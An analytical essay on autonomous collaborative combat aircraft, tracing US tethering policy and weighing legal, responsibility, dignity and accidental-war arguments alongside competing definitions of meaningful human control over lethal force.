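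Byrnes also suggested a simpler rule, under which the machine may fire freely on uninhabited aircraft but needs an operator's consent to take a human life. This works for targets too small to hold anyone, such as most attack drones, but for a fighter-sized jet the software would have to determine whether anyone is aboard. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, one attraction of collaborative combat aircraft is that an enemy will struggle to tell one from an F-35, and so must treat each as a fully armed crewed fighter. An enemy's drones can create the same doubt. An old fighter converted into a drone is even harder to identify, since it may look exactly like one with a pilot.

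Suppose the software estimates a 5 per cent chance that someone is aboard and treats the aircraft as empty. If that estimate is right, ten such attacks have a 40 per cent chance of killing at least one person without consent. If the chance for each aircraft is 20 per cent, the figure rises to 89 per cent.

The alternative is to treat an aircraft as crewed whenever there is doubt. That keeps to the purpose of the rule, but then almost every attack on a jet needs human consent, and the rule saves hardly any time where speed was supposed to matter. The machine could fire on its own mainly at small drones and at missiles, which the Phalanx already shoots at without human consent.

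### From "untethered" to "tight control"

US policy on collaborative combat aircraft has moved towards keeping a person in the engagement decision. The Air Force calls an uncrewed aircraft "tethered" when it works under a crewed one. At an event in March 2023, generals said the new aircraft would also be able to carry out missions untethered, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. One of them, Major General Scott Jobe, said at the event that a person would be in or on the loop. He expected jamming to make this impossible at times, and said that planning, rules of engagement and autonomy would then let the drones "still be effective in the fight", according to DefenseScoop.

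In September 2024 Kendall took a much stricter position. He said armed drones had to be "under tight control", which for him included line-of-sight communications (Breaking Defense, *CCA drones may not be tied to NGAD, need line-of-sight control*, 2024). A drone that lost its link would return to base by default.

Browne and colleagues describe this as a complete shift, within 18 months, from heavy reliance on autonomy to complete reliance on tethering. That overstates the change a little, because the 2023 plan also included tethered drones. The important change was to the rule for a drone that lost its link, which was meant to stay useful in the fight in 2023 but to go home in 2024.

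Tests since then have kept a person in charge of the drone's tasks:

- In October 2025 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20, an older drone standing in for the new ones, on a mock mission, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*.
- A repeat, which The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reported in February, added simulated attacks on threats.
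- Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* describes a trial, announced in May 2026, in which a pilot sat in an F-35 on the ground and sent commands to a flying MQ-20 over a beyond-line-of-sight link.
- In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired a real AIM-120 missile at a digital target. The U.S. Air Force stressed that it was retaining human oversight of weapon release.

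In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot gave high-level instructions, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force has not disclosed which tasks, according to Airforce Technology. The pilot directed only one drone, whereas the Air Force had earlier planned for three to five per fighter, and by 2024 Kendall was talking about more. The flight is good evidence that the link and the commands work, but it shows little about what one pilot could manage in a battle. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready drones by 2032 and eventually 1,000 (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*).

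Current Pentagon guidance lets these drones manage their own flight paths but requires a human pilot to authorise an attack, according to Breaking Defense's *The autonomous CCA wingmen of 2030 may look nothing like today's assumptions* (2026). The article calls this a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". That description applies at most to the flying, because a pilot who must authorise each attack is in the loop for the decision to fire.

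Browne and colleagues have three objections to tethering. First, it gives up the main reason for having autonomous aircraft, their ability to fight when the enemy cuts communications, and makes an already busy pilot supervise unreliable machines. Second, the Air Force may have planned its future fleet using studies that assumed untethered drones, or tethered ones that worked far better than real ones will. Third, tethering makes the controlling fighter an obvious target, because destroying it takes all its drones out of the battle.

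On the last objection, if a pilot controls five drones, shooting down the pilot's plane removes six aircraft. In a force CSIS imagines, with 10 fighters and 100 drones, one such loss would remove 11. This holds only if nobody else can take over the drones. In 2023 General Charles Brown, the Air Force's chief of staff, was asking whether crews could direct them from a tanker or a radar plane, according to MOAA's *'Collaborative Combat Aircraft'*. With several possible controllers, losing one would matter much less, though the drones would need more links and the enemy would have more signals to look for. Browne and colleagues say such network designs need more study.

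Their first objection is harder to answer. If the drones must return to base whenever the enemy jams them, an air force that relies on them could lose much of its strength even if no aircraft is destroyed. Authorising attacks in advance would reduce this problem, but people would then be making the decision to fire longer before the attack.

### A duty to spare pilots

In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that commanders must not order people to take potentially lethal risks unless the risk helps achieve a worthwhile goal in a way that safer means cannot. It follows that commanders have a duty to use an uninhabited aircraft if it can do the job as well as a crewed one, provided that using it is not itself unjust.

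Strawser's duty supports only the part of premise 4 about taking people out of the cockpit. An operator in a distant ground station is just as safe approving a shot as letting software decide. A machine can therefore take the pilot's place in danger without taking over the decision to fire. Kendall's book conflates these two roles in the question of why we should prefer people to "kill and be killed in war" instead of machines.

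Tethering complicates this because it puts a person back near the fight. The F-22 pilot who stays close enough to control a drone despite jamming is at risk, and if Browne and colleagues are right, the enemy will try to shoot that pilot down first. Protecting the pilot could mean letting the drone fire without human approval. Strawser's principle would support that only if letting a machine decide to kill someone is not itself unjust.

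## Why people are thought to need control over lethal force

People who object to letting a machine decide whom to kill cite the law of war, responsibility, human dignity and the danger of accidental war. The first three arguments are weaker in air combat than on the ground, where civilians are often nearby and a soldier may surrender by raising his hands. The danger of accidental war is greater in the air, because armed jets from rival countries meet in peacetime and at high speed. Judging each argument also requires comparing machines' decisions with those of people, who have made some terrible mistakes in identifying aircraft.

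### Law

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has three relevant rules. Distinction allows an attacker to target only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible to check the target, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

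The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes this law, makes the fullest legal case for limits. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) starts from the premise that the three rules require people to judge the circumstances of a particular attack, and that they cannot hand this duty to a machine. Its second premise is that someone who switches on an autonomous weapon does not know what will trigger it, or exactly when and where. That person must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make while active, which is possible only if the area, the time and the types of target are tightly limited.

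This argument doesn't lead to a total ban. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are designed or used to attack people directly, and those whose effects their users cannot predict. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature", and only where no civilians are present and a person can step in. A warship is military by nature, whereas a truck that carries troops may later carry refugees. The ICRC's examples of such objects include fighter jets, so its treaty would apparently allow a supervised drone to pick out and attack an enemy fighter in closed airspace, even though the attack might kill the pilot.

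The treaty would probably rule out the FQ-X, the machine fighter Byrnes imagined, because he wanted it to learn during each fight and pass the lessons to other drones in the air. The ICRC considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature if its behaviour can change in this way after someone activates it. A program that stopped learning before take-off would be easier to justify.

The ICRC also does not accept speed as an excuse. If a weapon fires too quickly for anyone to intervene, and a slower one would allow a person to prevent civilian deaths, the rule of precaution may require the slower one. This applies only if using the slower weapon is feasible, which depends partly on military needs. An air force could argue that a drone that waits for approval will be shot down. That argument has some merit in a gun fight but much less at missile range, where there is usually time to ask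 for approval.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin answers the legal argument by comparing machines with real soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians, and only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Those who were very angry were about twice as likely to behave unethically. A robot would feel no anger, and it could hold fire when unsure because it need not protect itself. Arkin expects such machines to break the law less often than people do, though he admits it is too early to know.

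Little of his evidence comes from the air. He cites a finding that half of the F-86 pilots in the Korean War never fired their guns, but that suggests reluctance to kill more than cruelty. His point about self-preservation applies best to air combat. A pilot who thinks an unidentified jet is about to shoot has to choose between firing too early and perhaps dying, whereas a drone can fly closer and look. If the jet is hostile, the drone's owner loses only a machine. But waiting to be sure sacrifices the speed that was a main reason for letting the drone decide alone.

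In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) rejects the comparison with real soldiers. He argues that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. We expect people to obey the rules perfectly, even though they seldom do, and in his view we may not send a machine into combat if we expect it to break them. This standard seems too strict for honest mistakes. The law requires feasible precautions, and if one of two available weapons hits fewer civilians by mistake, that is a good reason to choose it.

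Sparrow has a more damaging objection to Pashakhanlou's proposal that machines refer hard cases to a person. Recognising that a case is hard takes the same judgement as resolving it, so a machine that can't be trusted to resolve hard cases can't be trusted to recognise them. Some image-recognition programs, for example, give wrong answers with high confidence. The cruder rule of requiring a person's consent whenever someone might be aboard avoids this problem but saves little time.

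### Iran Air 655

Arkin also mentions the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, a mistake that people made while fully in control. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the flight took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian warplanes also used. The ship's crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. It did not answer their radio warnings, and they shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people aboard.

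Some of the crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them and sending a military identification code, but the ship's recordings showed that it was climbing and sending a civilian one. The US Navy's investigators thought stress and the unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part. Arkin calls this "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe, and he argues that robots need not do this.

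The captain had more than three minutes to decide, so his reaction time was not the problem. Software working from the recorded data would not have mistaken the airliner's climb for a descent, but it might still have fired. The ship's radar could not tell an Airbus from a fighter, and a program set to fire on any unidentified aircraft that approached and did not respond to warnings would have fired on this one. The case is good evidence for software that checks a crew's beliefs, for example by warning them that the target is climbing, but much weaker evidence for replacing the crew.

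### Responsibility

In Sparrow (2007), *Killer Robots*, an aircraft's software deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly face trial for what the machine did:

1. A side fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers cannot, if they gave warning of the weapon's limits or if it has learned to act in ways they could not foresee.
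3. The commander cannot, because the commander's orders did not determine what the machine chose to do.
4. The machine cannot, because it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

Sparrow adds that if a machine could suffer as a person does, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using machines to spare soldiers. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but don't understand enough to be fully responsible.

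Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison with child soldiers supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, and Kony is plainly responsible for the people they killed. Someone who lets a learner drive alone is likewise responsible if the learner crashes. By the same reasoning, a commander who sends out a machine that is not fully competent is responsible for the people it kills.

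This seems right about premise 3, at least where the commander knew of the danger. It doesn't cover the commander who took every reasonable care but whose drone still shot down an airliner. Simpson and Müller compare that case to a bridge that was built to a proper standard but collapses in rain of a kind expected once in 300 years, where nobody is to blame. They argue that public authorities should decide how reliable a weapon has to be, and that the crucial question is whether its use spreads risk fairly.

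Showing that a fighter meets such a standard would be harder than setting it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that software mistakes a friendly or civilian aircraft for an enemy less than once in 1,000 times, testers would need about 3,000 consecutive trials without an error. Only a simulator could run that many trials, and it would leave out any trick its designers had not thought of.

Sparrow's argument also applies to fewer weapons than it may seem to. In 2007 he accepted that existing weapons were like long-range artillery, whose users are responsible for shells that go astray. By 2016 he suspected that the argument depended on a richer kind of autonomy, and thought that some weapons then in development would have no agency. The programs that have flown fighters so far look more like artillery than like child soldiers, although they can behave in ways their designers did not expect.

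A common practical answer is to name an accountable person in advance. *The Future Combat Pilot* (Cook, 2023), written from within the Australian Defence Force, notes that nobody would charge a combat aircraft under military law. Cook wants an accountable pilot, preferably close to the fight and personally at risk. Yet he also expects an autonomous aircraft to detect a threat and launch a weapon within milliseconds, and doubts that a person could intervene unless the missile could be aborted in flight. The pilot would then take the blame for a shot they could not have stopped, which is the unfairness Sparrow had in mind.

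### The Black Hawks

Keeping people in control does not guarantee that anyone will answer for a mistake. In 1994, two F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two Black Hawk helicopters, killing 26 people. The pilots' misidentification was only the last of several failures. The lead pilot had reported two slow radar contacts to an American radar plane, whose crew had been tracking the helicopters but did not tell him. The F-15s also queried the helicopters electronically and got no reliable friendly reply, partly because the helicopters were using a different code from the one the fighters were checking.

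People made all of these decisions, and each of them could point to something that somebody else should have done. Byrnes describes the disaster as the breakdown of a whole system of people, procedures, training and equipment, and notes that nobody went to prison. A court martial acquitted an officer from the radar plane, and the Air Force dropped its charges against one of the pilots.

Byrnes concludes that designers of autonomous fighters have to decide in advance who will take responsibility. He expects rules written in software to be easier to check for errors than rules people keep in their heads. He may well be right, and a drone could also keep a complete record of what it detected. But an autonomous fighter adds programmers, testers and suppliers of training data to the people who might be at fault. Sparrow points out that a similar problem arises when a pilot fires because software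 has labelled a contact as hostile. If the label was wrong, it is hard to say how much of the decision was the pilot's.

### Dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro and Christof Heyns, a lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, would object to killing by machine even if the machine obeyed the law perfectly and a named officer answered for everything it did. They hold that a person's life has a worth that requires another human being to consider whether to take it. A machine can classify a target without understanding what a death means, so in their view killing by machine wrongs the victim even when a soldier could lawfully have fired the same shot.

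Sparrow bases this idea on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that even in war, whatever we do to people intentionally must treat them as persons. When a machine chooses the target, Sparrow suggests, nobody stands in that relation to the person who dies. He also raises the best reply, which is that if the machine is only a tool, the relation is between the victim and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know who will die there either, and most people do not think this alone makes the missile an illegitimate weapon.

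That reply is especially strong in air combat. A pilot who fires at an aircraft 100 kilometres away, seen only as a symbol on a radar display, learns almost nothing about the person in the other cockpit, and a missile with its own radar finishes the attack. Asaro and Heyns could answer that somebody at least considered that aircraft at that moment and could have decided to spare it. This difference is real, but it is a weak reason to say that one death respects the victim and the other does not. It is weaker still if the comparison is with a commander who has approved attacks on every fighter in a block of sky for the next 20 minutes.

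As a fallback, Sparrow argues that respect depends partly on shared custom. Mutilating a dead enemy causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of what it expresses. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill, and interprets this hostility as a belief that killing people this way treats them "like vermin". *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, by ICRAC, a group that campaigns for robot arms control, similarly holds that almost universal repugnance could drive a ban. Such feelings may have some legal weight, because the Martens Clause, an old provision in the law of war, appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* describes an ICRC meeting on whether these principles could ever allow a machine to hold powers of life and death.

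Public feeling can change, as Sparrow accepts, and people who find autonomous killing repugnant may be picturing a robot hunting a man on foot rather than two jets exchanging missiles. But unlike the legal argument, the dignity argument gives anyone who accepts it a reason to keep a person in the decision however accurate the sensors and software become. It does not apply when the opposing aircraft has nobody on board.

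### Accidental war

The argument from stability concerns everyone a war might kill. Paul Scharre has warned of a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell steeply within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another, then largely recovered. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall.

Rival armed drones could react to one another in a similar way. Neither side can test its software against the other's, because both keep theirs secret. The drones can fire before any leader knows that something is wrong, and no exchange exists to impose a pause. An incident might therefore grow into a battle that neither government chose. Copies of the same program also share its faults, so a situation that fools one drone may fool a whole formation, whereas two pilots might disagree. Cook fears that a single aircraft with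 authority to fire could start a conflict by shooting down the wrong plane.

This danger seems most realistic in air combat. In November 2015 a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian bomber that, by Turkey's account, had spent 17 seconds in Turkish airspace. The Turkish pilots were following rules their government had set beforehand. A program could easily apply a rule like "fire on military aircraft that cross the border and ignore warnings", but it would do so even in the rare case when the government would have preferred to let the intruder go.

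The best reply is that an uncrewed aircraft can make a crisis less dangerous. When Iran shot down an American Global Hawk in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it might have killed 150 people and would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. A drone's owner can also forbid it to fire in peacetime, since being hit first would not endanger a crew. But Iran may have been more willing to shoot because nobody was aboard. Sparrow similarly worries that governments may send robots on more aggressive missions, and start wars more easily, when none of their own people can die.

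Most of that reply, like Sparrow's worry, concerns who is in the aircraft, so the Global Hawk case doesn't support letting software decide when to fire. No flash war has happened, and share trading is only a loose guide to how armed forces behave. But being wrong could do very great harm, and keeping a person's approval has little downside in peacetime, when waiting usually doesn't risk losing a battle. For aircraft on patrol, this makes stability the most persuasive of the four arguments, though it is much weaker once a major war has begun.

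### Whether air combat is the easy case

Sparrow counts air-to-air combat among the areas where machines could reliably tell military from civilian targets, perhaps better than people can. Fighters differ from airliners in shape, speed and radar signature. No crowds or houses surround a target in the air, although wreckage falls on whatever is below. If the enemy aircraft also has no crew on board, shooting it down need not kill anyone. These are good reasons to think the legal objection is weaker in air combat than in a city.

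The reliability of a "hostile" label depends on the ratio of civilian to hostile aircraft. Suppose that software correctly labels 95 per cent of hostile aircraft and wrongly labels one airliner in 1,000 as hostile. In a war over closed airspace, there might be 100 hostile aircraft for every airliner that strays in, and only about one "hostile" label in 95,000 would belong to an airliner. In a crisis with the air routes still open, there might be 1,000 airliners for each hostile aircraft, and about half of the "hostile" labels would be wrong, even though the software's error rates are the same.

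The *Vincennes* was in the second situation, with fighting on the water and scheduled flights overhead. Governments do not always close their airspace when shooting starts. Iran's was still open in January 2020, when its air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran and killed 176 people. People have also shot down airliners after seeing them up close. In 1983 a Soviet fighter pilot followed a Korean airliner closely enough to see its lights, then shot it down on orders from the ground, killing 269 people.

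Some military aircraft are not lawful targets, but their shape does not show this. The law protects crews who surrender, but the ICRC points out that there is no single agreed way to surrender. States disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to talk. A pilot in a crippled jet may have no working radio. Sparrow thinks "surrender beacons" might work better for aircraft and ships than for soldiers, but recognising a machine too damaged to fight would still be very hard. A human pilot at missile range could seldom recognise one either.

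A defector's approach can look just like an attack. Viktor Belenko, a Soviet pilot who flew his MiG-25 to Japan in 1976, came in low and unannounced. When an Iraqi pilot flew a MiG-21 to Israel in 1966, Israeli fighters escorted him in because their commanders had arranged the defection. Even with better sensors, a drone could not have detected which of these men was expected. Someone would have had to pass on that information, and requiring a person to approve each shot creates one more chance for it to arrive before the drone fires.

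Identifying friendly aircraft is probably the hardest problem in a full-scale war. Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27, so even software that recognises the type perfectly cannot determine from that alone whose aircraft it is. Electronic identification helps, but a missing reply may mean only that a transponder is broken or a code is wrong. Highly automated air defences have misidentified friendly aircraft, as when American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet in 2003.

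An air force could reduce all these risks by letting drones fire freely only inside a block of airspace that it has cleared of everyone else. Sparrow calls such a block a "kill box", and it comes close to the limits the ICRC wants. Somebody would have to make sure it stayed empty. The F-15 pilots in 1994 believed they were patrolling such a space because their orders required fighters to sweep the zone each day before any other aircraft entered, but the Black Hawks had gone in ahead of them.

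## What meaningful human control means

Nearly everyone who has tried to define meaningful human control agrees that a person who fires whenever a light comes on does not have it. They disagree about whether anyone has to be involved at the moment a weapon fires. Under some definitions, a commander who approved an attack 20 minutes earlier is still in control, while under others even a pilot who approved it two seconds earlier may not be.

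### Where the phrase came from

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in April 2013, in a commentary on its own government's policy. A minister had just assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Yet a Ministry of Defence document from 2011 had called it "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires on the evidence of its own sensors, and said this could be legal. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Article 36 (2013) pointed out that somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so a bare promise of "human control" rules out very little. The group wanted control to be "meaningful", and set three requirements:

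- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects and the reason for treating a particular object as a target.
- **Action.** A person has to do something to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the results.

The group applied these requirements to "individual attacks". One attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful if a weapon makes further attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

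That November, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked diplomats at what point human control ceases to be meaningful. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under this United Nations treaty, and "meaningful human control" became a major theme of their first meeting on the subject, in May 2014. At that meeting, ICRAC, the robot arms control group, proposed a much stricter standard, under which a commander would need full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target, and a way to call off the attack quickly.

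### Informed decisions

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought ICRAC's standard described a kind of control that soldiers have rarely had. The soldiers who fired a catapult could not call back the stone, and they did not have a full view of where it would land. A standard that most weapons in history would fail cannot identify what is new about autonomous weapons.

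Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, therefore started from the weapons that armed forces already use without much controversy, and looked for what their users have in common. They arrived at three components:

1. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
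3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and its users have trained with it, so that people can control it effectively.

A person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on fails the first two. A fighter pilot who shoots at a distant radar contact also acts on what a machine displays, but passes because the pilot combines that information with other knowledge and judges whether to fire.

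How much one person has to know depends on what other people have already decided. A pilot who bombs a building that commanders and lawyers chose can rely on their work, and each person answers for their own part. Horowitz and Scharre leave open the level at which control has to operate, which might be the order for a particular attack, the rules of engagement above it, or even the design of the weapon. This makes their definition easy for armed forces to accept, but it leaves much undecided about a drone that acts on a general authorisation.

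### Before, during and after an attack

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 describe three layers of human control. Before a war, people design weapons that are predictable, reliable and transparent, and train those who will use them. During the war, a commander weighs what a weapon will probably do in a particular place and time against the risk of unwanted results. Afterwards, there is a system for holding people to account.

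All three layers matter, but the middle one is the reason for the other two. Roff and Moyes argue that the law of war places its duties of care on the people who "plan or decide upon" an attack, and so calls for human judgement on each attack. A general who approves a whole campaign is too far from events to exercise that judgement. They conclude that a weapon must not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

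They don't require a person to approve every shot, however. They do require some means of timely intervention, but "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention could come from another machine. In a later article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff explained that the idea had always meant the rules and processes by which people manage the conduct of war, not physical control of the weapon.

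The weak point is the word "attack", which, as Roff and Moyes acknowledge, has no agreed limits in space or time. If a drone meets four enemy fighters flying together and fires at all of them, that looks like one attack. If it meets them one at a time, five minutes apart, that looks more like four attacks, and the drone would need three more orders. There is no obvious place to draw the line between these cases. An air force that wanted more freedom could call everything its drone did in an afternoon a single attack. Roff and Moyes foresaw this, and it is one reason they want an explicit requirement of control, which states could use to resist such broad readings of the word.

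### Tracking and tracing

The most detailed philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), adapts a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that people are responsible for what they do if the process behind the action responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first condition, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. The paper treats a weapon, its software and the people around it as one such process and applies the same two conditions to it, without mentioning attacks.

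Their first condition is *tracking*. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They spell this out with an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let *P* be the statement "the aircraft ahead is an airliner". The software tracks *P* if both of these hold:

- if *P* were true, the software would register that it was true;
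- if *P* were false, the software would not register it as true.

Each condition concerns what would happen in other circumstances, so a long run of right answers does not show that it is met. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Combat software would have the same fault if every hostile jet in its training had approached from the east. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require the software to act on the relevant facts, not just recognize them. If the commander's reasons for attacking do not cover airliners, the software has to hold fire when it finds one.

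The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who meets two requirements:

- they understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have;
- they understand, or are in a position to understand, that other people may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person must meet both conditions. Suppose the programmers know where the software is weak but assume the commander is responsible for deciding when to use it. The commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the software for lack of training. Nobody is then in meaningful control, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

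Tracing explains how a person can be in control without being there when the weapon fires. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. In the same way, a commander's control could lie entirely in the decision to send the aircraft out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this in principle. In 2018 they doubted that any weapon could yet track well enough to start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. But they pointed out that people can simplify the environment, for instance by giving driverless cars their own lanes. Closing a block of airspace to everyone else would simplify a drone's environment in the same way.

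Their account implies that control does not make a weapon's use right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack has full control of it, which is why a court could convict. They also leave others to decide whose reasons the system should track and how reliably. An engineer could not build anything from their account until someone had answered both questions.

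### Different levels for different weapons

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini think it a mistake to look for one standard that fits every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, start from what control is for. Someone has to be able to stop a faulty weapon from hitting civilians, a court must be able to hold someone responsible, and decisions about people's lives must be human decisions. How much control this takes varies, so they adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

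1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks the target, and a person can veto it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets within limits that people set beforehand.

Their default is level 1 or 2. Less human control would require states to agree on an exception for that kind of weapon and use. Level 3 might be acceptable for attacks on crewed vehicles in places with no civilians, such as the high seas. They would consider level 4 only for defence against objects such as incoming shells. They regard level 5 as incompatible with meaningful control, unless the area and time are so narrow that the commander in effect chooses each target.

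This is by far the most usable account, because a lawyer could look at a weapon and say which level it operates at. But it depends on agreements that states have not made. Until they do, the default applies to every system, including defensive ones that have been in service for decades.

The philosopher Seumas Miller also treats control as a matter of degree. He argues that software that learns from experience is less predictable, which weakens control without necessarily ending it. According to Miller (2025), whether enough control remains depends on factors such as how far the weapon can travel, how much harm it can do, how close civilians are, and whether it stops learning during a mission. He would prohibit weapons that leave people out of the loop, but thinks some weapons with a person on the loop may be acceptable under strict conditions.

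Miller adds another factor, which he admits is more problematic. A country fighting for its existence, as he suggests Ukraine may be, might be justified in accepting less control. The argument has some merit, because losing such a war would do enormous harm. But most governments at war can persuade themselves that their survival is at stake, so the standard would tend to weaken when people most needed it.

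### Control spread across the planning

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who talked with more than 50 practitioners about how armed forces choose targets, thinks it is a mistake to start with a weapon and ask who controls it, as all these accounts do. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), on the ICRC's law and policy blog, she describes an F-16 pilot on an ordinary bombing mission.

A pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on an overcast night in heavy rain. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. Before take-off the pilot receives the coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a recommendation on which satellite-guided bombs to use. The pilot flies within range of the compound, the computer indicates when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. The bombs steer themselves to the coordinates. The pilot never sees the compound or considers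 whether hitting it is lawful.

Ekelhof concludes that control was spread over many people, most of whom had finished their work before the aircraft took off. Someone who looked only at the cockpit might conclude that nobody was in control, because the pilot is close to being the person with the light bulb. Ekelhof would ask whether the armed force as a whole controls the critical decisions about targets, rather than whether the pilot controls the bomb.

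Ekelhof's account describes planned bombing convincingly, and it challenges the assumption that a person in the cockpit guarantees human judgement. It is less helpful for air combat. Planners can assess a compound in advance because it will still be there when the bomb falls, but they cannot plan an attack on a particular fighter that has not yet taken off. Ekelhof acknowledges that the pilot's role may be very different when targets appear unexpectedly. Her account also does not specify how much control is enough. If control can lie anywhere in a large organisation, it is hard to say when the organisation has lost it.

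### Four cases

Four situations from air combat show where the accounts differ:

- **A long-range missile.** A pilot chooses a radar contact 100 kilometres away and fires. In the last seconds the missile finds the aircraft with its own radar.
- **Consent in two seconds.** A collaborative combat aircraft selects a crewed enemy fighter and asks a pilot in a nearby jet for permission to fire. The pilot agrees two seconds later.
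- **A jammed link.** A commander has approved attacks on any enemy fighter in a block of sky for 20 minutes. The enemy jams the link, and the drone finds a fighter and shoots it down.
- **An incoming missile.** A crew has switched on a defensive system, which detects a missile and destroys it without asking anyone.

Horowitz and Scharre discuss the first case directly, along with a case very similar to the last. Most of the other verdicts in the table are inferences from the definitions.

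| Account | Long-range missile | Consent in two seconds | Jammed link | Incoming missile | Must a person act when the weapon fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Controlled | If the pilot knows why this aircraft is a target | Probably not controlled | If the crew limits where and when the system runs | Only to start each attack |
| ICRAC | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled | Yes, with time to think |
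| Horowitz and Scharre | Controlled | If the pilot makes an informed decision | Possibly controlled | Controlled | No |
| Roff and Moyes | Controlled | If the pilot understands the situation | For one attack at most | Probably controlled | Only to order each attack |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Probably controlled | If the tracking and tracing conditions hold | Only in very orderly airspace | Probably controlled | No |
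| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Controlled | Only under an agreed exception | Not controlled, unless the limits are very narrow | Only under an agreed exception | Yes, or be able to veto |
| Ekelhof | Depends on the planning | Depends on the planning | Depends on the planning | Depends on the planning | No |
| Miller | Controlled | Probably controlled | Not controlled | If someone can intervene | No, but someone must be able to intervene |

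Apart from ICRAC, almost everyone accepts the long-range missile, even though it flies for nearly two minutes and might lock on to another aircraft at the end. The pilot chose the target, which puts the shot at level 1 for Amoroso and Tamburrini. They would judge it differently if the pilot had fired into an area of sky and let the missile select a target there. The British Brimstone missile could select ground vehicles in this way, searching a box that its operator had drawn on the map. The Royal Air Force found that mode incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 asked for a modified version that let a person select the target with a laser.

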